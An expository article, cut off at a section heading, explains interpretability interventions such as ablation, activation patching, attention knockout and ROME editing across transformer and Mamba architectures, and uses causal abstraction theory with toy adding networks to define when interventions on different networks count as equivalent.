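# Equivalent causal interventions across neural network architectures

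## Network components and the interventions that target them

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network computes its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. Much of its evidence comes from interventions, in which a researcher runs the network, changes one internal value, and measures how much the output changes. For example, if a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", but no longer does so when the researcher erases the output of one part of the network, then that part contributed to the answer.

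A network's architecture, meaning the kinds of parts it has and how they connect, determines which parts a researcher can change. Most of the standard interventions were designed for the transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, note that researchers developed and tested its methods predominantly on transformer language models. Other architectures are now in wide use, including recurrent models and hybrids, which combine attention layers with recurrent layers. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, name Jamba, Zamba, Falcon-Mamba and RecurrentGemma among those released at scale. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, report that large hybrids match pure transformers while running much more efficiently. To learn what each kind of layer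 does in a hybrid, researchers need interventions that work on both kinds, and some reason to think that the interventions test the same thing in each.

### A transformer layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Layer after layer then updates these vectors. A transformer layer never overwrites the vector at a position. It adds to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Writing $r$ for the residual stream and leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues describe a layer as two additions:

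$$r' = r + \mathrm{Attn}(r), \qquad r_{\text{next}} = r' + \mathrm{MLP}(r')$$

The residual stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the layers below have added. A researcher can therefore intervene by removing or swapping one contribution while leaving the rest of the sum unchanged.

Attention is the only part of the layer that moves information between token positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. At every position, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones to get one score per position. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head averages the values using these weights, and a final matrix maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. At the word "in" of the Eiffel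 Tower sentence, a head might put a weight of 0.7 on "Tower" and spread the other 0.3 over the remaining words.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix that expands it to several times as many entries, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that restores the original size. Broadly, attention moves information between positions and the MLP transforms it, often by adding a fact about the thing the text has just mentioned.

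### A Mamba layer

*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) introduced the main alternative considered here, a state-space model (SSM) of the same name. An SSM is a sequence model that carries a fixed-size recurrent state from token to token and does not access earlier tokens directly. Mamba keeps the residual stream, but everything else in the layer is different. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) describes the layer in a handful of equations, which amount to the following steps.

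1. Two matrices project the layer's input into two branches, a main branch and a gate branch. Each has twice as many channels (entries of the vector) as the residual stream.
2. On the main branch a short convolution replaces each channel's value by a weighted sum of its values at the current token and the few tokens before it. A nonlinear function called SiLU follows.
3. From the result the layer computes, for every token, a step size $\Delta$ and two vectors $B$ and $C$.
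4. Every channel updates its recurrent state and reads an output from it.
5. The gate branch passes through SiLU, and the layer multiplies the two branches together channel by channel.
6. An output projection, the matrix $W_o$, brings the product back to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds it there.

The fourth step is the heart of it. For one channel with input $x_t$ at token $t$ and state $h_t$, Lahoti and colleagues write the update as

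$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\,h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t$$

$A$ consists of learned negative numbers, so $e^{\Delta_t A}$ lies between 0 and 1 and is the fraction of the old state that the channel keeps. $B_t$ controls how the token enters the state. The channel's output, $y_t = C_t^{\top} h_t$, is a sum of its state values weighted by $C_t$. The step size $\Delta_t$ controls both forgetting and writing. With $A=-1$, a step size of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old state and writes almost nothing of the new token, while a step size of 3 keeps about 5% and writes the token strongly. Because $\Delta_t$ depends on the input, the layer can skip a filler word and store a name.

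In a walk-through on the Alignment Forum, Danielle and Paulo report that the version with 2.8 billion parameters has 5,120 channels per layer and 16 state values per channel. This gives each layer 81,920 state values. These values and the last few inputs that the convolution still holds are all that a layer retains of the preceding text, regardless of its length.

"Gate" can mean either of two parts of this layer. One is the step size $\Delta$, which generalises the gates of older recurrent networks and which Jiang and Zhang call the Δ-gate. The other is the multiplication in step 5. Below, "gate" means the multiplicative gate and "step size" means $\Delta$. The gate acts on each token separately, and Gu and Dao argue that it cannot select which tokens to remember. They tested this on a task in which a model must copy certain tokens that appear at random spacings. A Mamba block with the gate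 and an older SSM, whose parameters do not depend on the input, reached 56.4% accuracy. An input-dependent SSM reached 97.0% without the gate and 99.8% with it.

| | Transformer layer | Mamba layer (Mamba-1) |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Yes | Yes |
| What moves information between tokens | Attention heads | Short convolution and recurrent state |
| Record of earlier tokens | A key and a value for each one | One state of fixed size |
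| Token-to-token weights | Computed at every step; sum to one | Not computed; recoverable by algebra, with no fixed sum |
| Input-dependent step size | No | Yes, one per channel |
| Multiplicative gate | Only in some MLP variants | Yes |
| Separate MLP | Yes | No |
| Matrices that write to the residual stream | Two (attention output, MLP output) | One ($W_o$) |

The right-hand column describes Mamba-1, and later versions differ. In Mamba-1 the layer computes $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ from the output of the convolution, so a researcher who overwrites that output also changes how much of the earlier state the layer keeps. In Mamba-2, Dao and Gu compute $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ directly from the layer's input, so the same overwrite changes only the content that enters the state. Mamba-3 can work without the short convolution and alternates its SSM blocks with MLP blocks again, so the claim that Mamba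 has no MLP is true only of some versions.

### Ablation and patching

Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", a model assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.80. (The probabilities in this example are invented.) A researcher suspects that the vector one MLP outputs at the token "Tower" contributes to this prediction.

Ablating the component means replacing its output vector with an uninformative one and running the rest of the network as usual. Zero ablation replaces the vector with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a set of texts, and resample ablation with the component's output on another input, such as "The Colosseum is in". If ablation lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.80 to 0.30, the component mattered for that prediction.

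How much a component mattered depends on what replaces its output. An activation of zero has no special meaning in a network, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If a component's output always stays near 5, then 0 is a very abnormal value for it, and some of the damage will come from that abnormality. Mean and resample ablation use values closer to those that occur in normal running. They also delete less, because they remove the information that varies across the reference texts and preserve whatever is constant, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. If every reference text has the form "The [landmark] is in", the average still carries the fact that a place name should come next, and only the identity of the landmark is lost. If the reference is random encyclopedia text, both are lost.

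Mean and resample ablation can also give different results. Mean ablation inserts one average value, while resample ablation, done properly, inserts many different values in turn and averages the resulting effects. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) stresses this distinction. If a component outputs +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, and a later part squares that output, mean ablation inserts 0 and the later part computes 0, a result it never produces in normal running. Resample ablation inserts either +1 or −1, so the later part always computes 1.

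Activation patching asks a more pointed question, namely whether one internal value carries the information that separates two inputs. It takes three runs.

- In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the researcher stores its internal values. The probability of "Paris" is $p = 0.80$.
- In the corrupted run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in". The probability of "Paris" is now $p^* = 0.02$.
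- In the patched run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one internal value with its counterpart from the clean run. Everything downstream of that value then runs normally. Say the probability of "Paris" rises to 0.41.

The indirect effect of the patched value is the share of the lost probability that it restores. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, define it as

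$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{p^*_{\text{patched}} - p^*}{p - p^*} = \frac{0.41 - 0.02}{0.80 - 0.02} = 0.50$$

A value of 0 means the patch recovered nothing, and 1 means it fully recovered the clean answer. Recent work such as *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula multiplied by 100.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the method as causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, but reported only the numerator. On 1,000 facts in the transformer GPT-2 XL, corrupting the subject of the sentence lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at a single point, layer 15 at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, a little under half. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

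Raw points are hard to compare across two architectures because a model that was more confident to begin with has more points to lose. Dividing by $p - p^*$ corrects for this, but the ratio is unreliable when that difference is small. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.06 in the clean run and 0.05 in the corrupted run, a fluctuation of 0.01 counts as complete recovery, and Barez and colleagues warn that the ratio can be well above 1 or below 0. Results also depend on how the input is corrupted. Meng and colleagues added random noise to the subject's token vectors, whereas Sharma and colleagues swapped in another subject, which keeps the model on ordinary text. Their figures for GPT-2 XL and Mamba are therefore not on the same scale.

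Patching a clean value into a corrupted run tests whether that value is enough to restore a behaviour, while patching a corrupted value into a clean run, which is resample ablation, tests whether the corruption breaks it. The two tests can give different results. If two heads each supply "Paris" independently, restoring either one recovers the answer, but corrupting only one does not remove it. Path patching refines the method by changing a single route between components and holding the other routes fixed.

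### Two interventions that lose their target

None of the operations described so far requires a transformer, because a researcher can zero, average or patch any vector in any network. Interventions defined in terms of a particular component are harder to transfer to other architectures.

Attention knockout is an intervention that blocks chosen attention edges. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used it to find where a transformer moves facts from one word to another. For example, to stop information moving from "Tower" to "in" at some layers, a researcher sets the attention weight between those two positions to zero there. If "Paris" becomes unlikely, the fact was crossing at those layers. A known limitation is that information may already have crossed in an earlier layer, but the method removes only the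 chosen edges. Mamba has no such weight to set. By the time a layer reaches "in", it has already blended "Tower" into the same state values as every other token. Sharma and colleagues therefore could not isolate a single pair of tokens, and instead blocked a token from all later ones.

The other is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method with which Meng and colleagues rewrote single facts. It treats the second matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a memory that maps keys to values. The key $k_*$ is the vector that enters $W$ at the last token of the subject, here "Tower". The value $v_*$ is an output vector, found by optimisation, that makes the model answer "Rome" in place of "Paris". ROME then changes the matrix to

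$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(S^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(S^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where $S$ records how keys typically vary over Wikipedia text. Multiplying out gives $\hat W k_* = v_*$ exactly, and $S$ keeps the disturbance to other keys small. On a standard test of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% after.

Mamba-1 has no MLP and so no such matrix. The same algebra fits other matrices it does have, including $W_o$ and the two input projections, but doesn't show which of them, if any, is the counterpart. Even in a model that has the matrix ROME edits, that matrix may be the wrong one to edit. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in transformers based on Qwen, a family of open models, the early attention layers contribute more to recalling a fact at the subject's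 last token than the MLPs do.

### Four ways a component can be missing

"Mamba lacks this component" can describe four rather different situations, and they leave a researcher with different problems.

One architecture may lack the component that an intervention targets in another. A transformer stores a key and a value for each earlier token, so a researcher can alter the entry for "Tower" alone. Mamba has no per-token entries to alter. Likewise, a transformer has no recurrent state, so an experiment that edits Mamba's state between two words can't be repeated on it directly. Any substitute intervention has to act on a different quantity, and the researcher has to explain why that quantity is relevant.

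A component may be merged with another. Gu and Dao built the Mamba block by combining an SSM block with the MLP block of a transformer. The Mamba block may well still perform the functions of both, but they share the output projection $W_o$. Ablating the output of $W_o$ therefore removes the recurrent branch and the gate branch together, whereas ablating a transformer's MLP leaves that layer's attention output intact.

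The matching component may exist but serve many channels at once. In Mamba-1, every channel has its own step size. Mamba-2 groups channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128, with one step size per head. The 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model that Jiang and Zhang studied has 80 heads per layer, while its Mamba-1 counterpart has 5,120 separate channels. An experiment on one channel's step size in Mamba-1 therefore becomes an experiment on a whole head in Mamba-2. A researcher could override the value for one channel in the code, but that would put the network into a condition its own weights can never produce.

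Or the component may be present without a constraint that the original obeys. Substituting the recurrence into itself gives Mamba's output at token $t$ as a sum over earlier tokens, in which token $s$ has the coefficient

$$C_t^{\top}\, e^{(\Delta_{s+1}+\dots+\Delta_t)A}\,\Delta_s B_s$$

This looks much like an attention weight, and Dao and Gu show that Mamba-2's whole table of coefficients has the form of attention without softmax and with an added decay factor. Suppose an attention head has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on three tokens and a researcher blocks the first before softmax. The other two grow to 0.6 and 0.4, because the weights must still add up to one. Mamba has no softmax here, so setting one of its coefficients to zero leaves the others unchanged. The sum-to-one rule is also the usual explanation for why transformers put a great deal of attention on the first token of a text,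 since the weights must add up to one even when no earlier token is useful. Jiang and Zhang found a similar concentration in Mamba, where step sizes are unusually large at the start of a text and at line breaks. That rule can't be the cause in Mamba, because its coefficients don't have to add up to one.

An attention weight can be described as a number the network computes as it runs or as one a researcher derives afterwards. Mamba has attention weights only in the second sense, and they are unconstrained. The first description suggests blocking a token where it enters the recurrence, while the second suggests deleting one entry from the derived table. These two interventions can give different results on the same sentence.

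## When two interventions on different networks count as the same

To choose between these two substitutes for attention knockout, or to reject both, a researcher needs a definition of sameness that does not mention attention. The theory of causal abstraction provides one. It was first developed to determine when a simple causal description of a system, such as the temperature and pressure of a gas, is faithful to a detailed one, such as the motions of its molecules. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) extended the theory to neural networks and showed that most of the field's intervention methods fit within it. The paper compares one network with one simple algorithm. Comparing two networks takes the additional step of finding an algorithm that describes both and comparing them through it.

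### Causal models and ways to change them

A deterministic causal model consists of a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and a mechanism for each, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of the others. A neural network has this form, with its activations as the variables and the operations that its weights define as the mechanisms. A recurrent network also fits if every token gets its own copy of the state. Geiger and colleagues write $\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{M})$ for the complete assignments of values that satisfy every mechanism of the model $\mathcal{M}$. A model without loops has exactly one such assignment, which for a network is the list of all activations in one run.

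An intervention edits mechanisms. In Geiger and colleagues' smallest example, $X$ is a digit from 0 to 9 and $Y$ is true when $X$ is greater than 5. They distinguish three ways to change $Y$.

- A hard intervention replaces the mechanism with a constant, for example "$Y$ is true".
- A soft intervention replaces it with another function, for example "$Y$ is true when $X$ is at most 5".
- An interventional takes the old mechanism and turns it into a new one, for example "compute whatever $Y$'s mechanism computes, then negate it".

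Here the soft intervention and the interventional have the same effect when applied once, because negating "more than 5" gives "at most 5". Applying the interventional a second time reverses the negation and restores the original model, while repeating the soft intervention changes nothing further.

Zeroing a component's output or replacing it with a stored vector is a hard intervention. Scaling the output or subtracting part of it is an interventional, because the result depends on what the component would have computed. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) calls such changes "parametric interventions".

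Earlier versions of the theory covered only hard interventions, and *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022) added soft ones. Geiger and colleagues needed interventionals because a network often spreads one piece of information over many activations, each of which also carries other information. Changing one direction in a vector and leaving the rest alone requires knowing the rest. In their example, setting the tens digit of 347 to 9 gives 397. The result depends on the old number, but the change behaves like a hard intervention on a variable called "tens digit". If a researcher sets the tens digit twice, only the second setting remains, and the tens and units digits can be set in either order with the same result. Geiger and colleagues call a family of changes with these two properties an intervention algebra, and they build the theory on such families. Negation does not qualify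 because negating a value twice restores the original.

### The exact-transformation equation

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) introduced the central definition. Its opening example is total blood cholesterol, which doctors once treated as a cause of heart disease. Trials that used diets to raise or lower it contradicted each other, because total cholesterol merges two variables, LDL and HDL, that have opposite effects on heart disease. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on patients, so "raise total cholesterol" describes several interventions with different results.

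The definition rules out such cases. In Geiger and colleagues' notation, a simple model $\mathcal{M}^*$ is an exact transformation of a detailed model $\mathcal{M}$ if

$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{M}_{I})) = \mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{M}^*_{\omega(I)})$$

for every intervention $I$ that $\omega$ covers. $\mathcal{M}_I$ is the detailed model after the intervention. The function $\tau$ translates a complete assignment of values in $\mathcal{M}$ into one in $\mathcal{M}^*$, and $\omega$ translates interventions on $\mathcal{M}$ into interventions on $\mathcal{M}^*$. The left side means: intervene on the detailed model, run it, and translate the outcome. The right side means: translate the intervention, apply it to the simple model, and run that. Both routes must end in the same place. With cholesterol they can't, because $\omega$ sends both diets to the same change in the total while the patients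 fare differently.

$\omega$ must map at least one intervention on the detailed model to each intervention on the simple one. It must also preserve order, meaning that if one intervention is part of a larger one, the same holds for their translations. Rubenstein and colleagues deliberately did not require $\omega$ to be one-to-one, since that would limit how much simpler $\mathcal{M}^*$ could be.

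Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, objected that the definition is too permissive. Suppose $X_2$ copies $X_1$ in one model, and the two variables are independent in another. If the only interventions allowed on the first model set $X_1$, and the only ones allowed on the second set both variables to the same value, then every intervention results in $X_1 = X_2$. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, although their mechanisms differ. A comparison of architectures can have the same problem if a researcher picks a few interventions on each network and pairs them freely.

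Beckers and Halpern address this by deriving $\omega$ from $\tau$ instead of leaving it as a free choice. Some interventions then have no translation. In their election example, 99 voters fall into three groups of 33, and the simple model records only each group's total. Setting all 33 votes in a group fixes its total, but setting only the third voter's vote does not, so no intervention on the totals corresponds to it.

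### Constructive abstraction

For networks, the useful special case is constructive abstraction. Each variable of the high-level model gets its own non-overlapping group of activations and a function that computes the variable's value from that group. The remaining activations go into a discard group. This assignment is the correspondence map, and it determines $\tau$ and $\omega$. If that pair satisfies the exact-transformation equation, the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network.

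Geiger and colleagues show that any correspondence map consists of three steps. Marginalising removes the discarded activations and connects what fed into them directly to what they fed into. Merging variables combines each group of variables into one. Merging values then treats different values of a combined variable as the same.

They demonstrate the steps on a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. It has three hidden units, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero:

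$$Y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad Y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad Y_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

The output is half the sum of the units $Y_1$, $Y_2$ and $Y_3$. For the inputs 5 and 3, the units are 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. Marginalising removes $Y_3$, so the output uses $x_1 + x_2$ directly. Merging variables joins $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ into a pair. Merging values reduces the pair to one bit, which records whether $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$. The resulting two-line algorithm finds out which number is larger, then outputs it.

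Geiger and colleagues offer this algorithm as a constructive abstraction of the network. It gives the right answer for every input, but abstraction also requires the two to agree under interventions, and they disagree when we intervene on the bit. Suppose we run the network on 1 and 4 but patch in the pair (2, 0) from the run on 5 and 3. In the algorithm, the bit now means "the first number is larger", so the output should be the first number, 1. The network computes $\tfrac12(2 + 0 + 1 + 4) = 3.5$. Merging the values into one bit discards the size of the difference, which the network uses. A high-level variable that kept the signed difference $x_1 - x_2$ would pass the same test.

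### The criterion for two networks

Now let a high-level model $H$ abstract two networks, $A$ and $B$, with maps $\tau_A, \omega_A$ and $\tau_B, \omega_B$. An intervention $i$ on $A$ and an intervention $j$ on $B$ are counterparts relative to $H$ if

$$\omega_A(i) = \omega_B(j)$$

In words, both translate into the same change to $H$. What makes this a useful definition is that the exact-transformation equation, applied once to each network, then gives

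$$\tau_A(\mathrm{Solve}(A_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega_A(i)}) = \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega_B(j)}) = \tau_B(\mathrm{Solve}(B_j))$$

So after the interventions, the two networks agree on every variable of $H$, including the output. This definition doesn't involve attention, gates or recurrent states, so $A$ could be a transformer and $B$ a Mamba model, and $i$ and $j$ could act on activations of different shapes.

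### Two networks that add three numbers

Network $A$ adds its inputs in sequence, computing $s = x_1 + x_2$ and then $y = s + x_3$. Network $B$ stores $t_1 = x_1$, $t_2 = x_2$ and $t_3 = x_3$ separately and adds them all at the end. This is a simplified version of the difference between a recurrent state, which blends tokens as they arrive, and attention, which keeps a separate entry for each. On the inputs (2, 3, 4), both networks output 9.

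Let $H$ be the algorithm $S = X_1 + X_2$, $Y = S + X_3$. The variable $S$ corresponds to $s$ in $A$ and to the pair $(t_1, t_2)$ in $B$, where its value is $t_1 + t_2$. The term $t_3$ goes into the discard group, and none of the experiments below intervenes on it.

Setting $s$ to 7 makes $A$ output 11. This intervention translates to "set $S$ to 7", as does every intervention on $B$ that fixes $t_1$ and $t_2$ to numbers that sum to 7. The pairs (2, 5), (7, 0) and (−10, 17) all make $B$ output 11. One intervention on $A$ therefore has infinitely many counterparts in $B$, and $H$ gives no reason to prefer any of them.

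Setting only $t_1$ to 4 also gives 11 on this input, because $4 + 3 = 7$, but this is a coincidence. On the inputs (2, 6, 4), setting $s$ to 7 still gives 11, while setting $t_1$ to 4 gives 14 because the sum still depends on the other term.

Suppose a researcher wants to remove the first token. In $B$ this is easy: set $t_1$ to 0, and the output is $0 + 3 + 4 = 7$. In $A$ the obvious imitation is to set $s$ to 0, but $s$ also contains the second token, so the output drops to 4. The change that works is

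$$s := s - x_1$$

which leaves $s = 3$ and gives 7. It is an interventional, and so is its translation, $S := S - X_1$. If the comparison admits only hard interventions, removing one token is finer than anything $H$ can express, and it has no counterpart in $A$ at all. Admitting interventionals supplies one, but with a catch. Zeroing $t_1$ a second time does nothing, while subtracting $x_1$ a second time leaves $s = 1$ and gives 5. Because of this the subtraction, as a repeatable operation, does not belong to an intervention algebra. The soft intervention $s := x_2$ has the same effect as one subtraction and can be repeated safely. In a toy network anyone can write it down. In a real one a researcher usually has to let the component compute its value and then take away one token's share, which within a single Mamba layer is at least possible, since unrolling the recurrence writes the state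 as a sum over tokens.

### Why the choice of high-level model matters

Whether two interventions are counterparts depends on $H$. An alternative, $H'$, first computes $X_2 + X_3$ and then adds $X_1$. $H'$ abstracts $B$, with $t_2$ and $t_3$ as the group for the partial sum, but it does not abstract $A$, because no group of activations in $A$ outside the first input carries $x_2 + x_3$. Setting the partial sum to 7 is a sensible experiment on $B$, but no intervention on $A$ is its counterpart relative to $H'$.

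The other extreme is a model with only three inputs and their total, and no intermediate variables. It abstracts every network that adds correctly, but it can translate only interventions on inputs and outputs. Between the extremes, coarser models give a looser standard for counting interventions as the same. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that composing two exact transformations gives another exact transformation, so counterparts relative to $H$ remain counterparts relative to any simpler model that abstracts $H$, provided the simpler model's map covers them. The reverse does not hold, because a finer model may distinguish interventions that a coarser one groups together.

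In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) find the same dependence when they ask whether two whole networks share an algorithm. If the algorithm is a complete copy of one network and only one correspondence map is allowed, only that network implements it, whereas every network implements a trivial algorithm if any map is allowed. Their method doesn't require specifying the algorithm. It makes variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the task, then tests whether one network's variants can be distinguished from the other's using only their internal representations. The score is near 1 if they can't be distinguished.

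They tried it on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". Scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. The low score between families fits earlier studies that had found different circuits in them. All of these models are transformers, so a shared architecture does not guarantee a shared $H$. A researcher who carries an intervention from one transformer to another also has to show that the two models share an $H$.

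### Ablations that correspond to no value

An interchange intervention, the theory's name for activation patching, transfers well between networks. The input of the patched run is called the base, and the input that supplies the values is the source. With base (2, 3, 4) and source (5, 1, 8), a researcher would set $s$ to 6 in $A$ and $(t_1, t_2)$ to (5, 1) in $B$. Both changes translate to "set $S$ to 6", and both networks output 10. Nobody had to decide in advance what a 6 or a (5, 1) means, because the source input settles it. Geiger and colleagues build the correspondence map in just this way. They run the network and the high-level model on the same input, record the activations in a group and the value of its variable, and pair them. (Path patching also fits, as a chain of such interventions.)

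This construction gives no counterpart to activations that no input produces. If the inputs in the example are whole numbers from 1 to 10, then $s$ always lies between 2 and 20, so setting it to 0 corresponds to no value of $S$. $A$'s arithmetic still works at 0, but a trained network's later layers may not work on activations that no input produces.

Mean ablation can also insert a value that no input produces. If the sums in the reference set are 5, 6 and 8, their mean is 6.33, which no two whole numbers add up to. In other cases the mean happens to be a possible sum. Over all pairs from 1 to 10 it is exactly 11, so inserting it makes the rest of the network compute as if the first two numbers added up to 11, instead of deleting the information in $s$. Optimal ablation, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists as an option, inserts the constant that minimises the loss, but that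 constant may not be a value that any input produces either.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) places ablation values on a scale defined by a unit's values on a pair of inputs. The unit's value on the original input is +1, its value on the partner input is −1, and the midpoint is 0. If the unit's value is 6 on the original and 4 on the partner, zero ablation lands at −5, well beyond the partner's value. Zero ablation is neutral only if the midpoint of the unit's two values is zero. In the paper's data, mean ablation reached a distance of 5.1, typically on pairs whose two values were close together.

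An interchange intervention avoids this problem but can run into another. Two inputs may produce the same activations while $H$ assigns its variable different values for them. The map would then have to send one activation vector to two values, so $H$ does not abstract the network under that grouping.

Geiger and colleagues nevertheless accommodate ablation by choosing a different high-level model, in which an output $Y$ depends on an input $X$ and a switch $Z$. When $Z$ is 0, $Y$ reproduces the network's normal behaviour, and when $Z$ is 1, it shows a degraded behaviour that the researcher has specified, such as captioning images of dogs incorrectly. The map sets $Z$ to 0 when the component has the value that the input would normally give it, and to 1 otherwise. Ablating the component translates to "set $Z$ to 1", whatever value the researcher inserts, and the abstraction holds if the specified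 behaviour results.

Zeroing an attention layer in a transformer and zeroing a recurrent branch in Mamba can count as the same intervention relative to this switch model, but only if the two intact networks behave alike on the inputs in question and the two damaged networks do too. Such a match is a real but limited finding, because the switch model has no variable for what the component computes. Geiger and colleagues write that ablation studies are meant to determine whether a network uses a concept and "do not characterize how that concept is used".

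### Approximate abstraction

No high-level model of a trained language model satisfies the equation perfectly, so in practice researchers measure how nearly it holds. Geiger and colleagues define approximate abstraction through three choices: a measure of similarity between the two sides of the equation, a probability distribution over the interventions to test, and a statistic, such as the average, to summarise the results. The usual version is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). It is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that $H$ predicts:

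$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{\text{tests on which the patched network and the patched } H \text{ give the same output}}{\text{all tests}}$$

If base and source are always the same input, the patch changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. Testing every combination of base and source inputs soon becomes impractical. One of Geiger and colleagues' toy tasks has only 81 inputs, but with one base and two sources there are already $81^3 = 531{,}441$ possible interventions.

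In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) applied the measure to a task almost identical to the example above. They trained GPT-2 small, a transformer with 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10, and tested which algorithm described it at each layer. Up to layer 4, models in which the three numbers are still separate scored highly, so the network resembled $B$. By layer 11, only the complete total was left. In between, no partial sum fitted well. Adding the first two numbers first, as $A$ does, scored higher than the other two orders, probably because a transformer can use the first number when it processes the second but cannot use the third. The trivial model, which adds all three at once, was perfectly accurate at every layer, but high accuracy is easy to reach when $H$ specifies little about the computation.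 The counterpart of "set $s$ to 7" in such a network therefore depends on the layer, and in the middle layers there may be only an approximate one.

Scores for two networks combine in a simple way. Suppose $A$ agrees with $H$ on 95% of 1,000 tests and $B$ agrees with $H$ on 90% of the same tests, where each test pairs an intervention on $A$ with its counterpart on $B$. $A$ fails on 50 tests and $B$ on 100, so at most 150 tests involve a failure. On the other 850 or more, both networks give $H$'s answer and therefore the same answer as each other. They agree on at least 85%. In general,

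$$\text{agreement}(A, B) \;\ge\; \mathrm{IIA}_A + \mathrm{IIA}_B - 1$$

The true figure may be higher, since the networks can fail on the same tests and give the same wrong answer. It can't exceed 95% here, because on at least 50 tests $B$ fails and $A$ doesn't. The guaranteed minimum drops quickly as scores fall. Two networks that each score 78% are certain to agree on only 56% of the tests, and two that each score 50% may not agree on any. If the two scores come from different sets of tests, there is no guaranteed minimum, however high the scores are.

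An average can also hide where the failures are. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small to compute "($p$ and $q$) or $r$", where each letter stands for a true-or-false condition. The hypothesis that one site in the middle of the network carries the final answer reached an IIA of about 0.78. They then sorted the inputs into two groups so that patching worked well within each group but badly between them. In one group "$p$ and $q$" was false, and in the other it was true. When it is false, the final answer is $r$, so a site that carries only $r$ looks as if it carries the answer.

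A score of 0.78 can mean that the hypothesis is almost perfect for some pairs of inputs and wrong for others. Similarly, if researchers validate a substitute intervention on short factual prompts, its translation may be right for those prompts but different for code or long documents, so the claim of equivalence extends only to inputs like those they tested.

### Three weaker standards

Comparisons between architectures often rely on something weaker than the criterion, most commonly a shared name. "Zero-ablate the first internal variable" describes both setting $s$ to 0 in $A$ and setting $t_1$ to 0 in $B$, but on the inputs (2, 3, 4) the outputs are 4 and 7, because $s$ contains two tokens and $t_1$ contains one. "Ablate the gate" has the same problem when a gate in one architecture performs a function that another architecture divides among several parts.

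A shared formula specifies exactly what is done to the activations, but whether two interventions count as the same depends on what those activations stand for. Setting $s$ to 7 gives 11, while setting $t_1$ to 7 gives 14, because 7 stands for a sum of two inputs in one network and a single input in the other. Conversely, $s := s - x_1$ and $t_1 := 0$ are counterparts even though their formulas differ.

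Two interventions can have the same effect on the loss, the measure of how wrong a model's outputs are, and still change the outputs in different ways. Matching the effect on the loss is appealing because it works for any two networks that do the same task. Suppose the loss is the squared error and the right answer is 9. Setting $s$ to 7 in $A$ produces 11, and removing the first token in $B$ produces 7. The loss is 4 in both cases, although the first intervention raised the sum by 2 and the second lowered it by 2.

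## Learning a correspondence between two networks, and why it may not be unique

The criterion for counterparts takes the two correspondence maps as given. For the small adding networks, the maps follow directly from the formulas. A trained network computes thousands of numbers per token, many of which contribute to several things at once, and nothing labels the ones that hold a particular variable. If the two networks have different architectures, the names and shapes of their components also offer little help in matching them. Researchers therefore learn the maps by proposing a variable, searching for activations that behave like it when swapped between runs, and checking the result on new inputs. But this search can succeed for reasons that have little to do with how the network normally works.

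### Distributed alignment search

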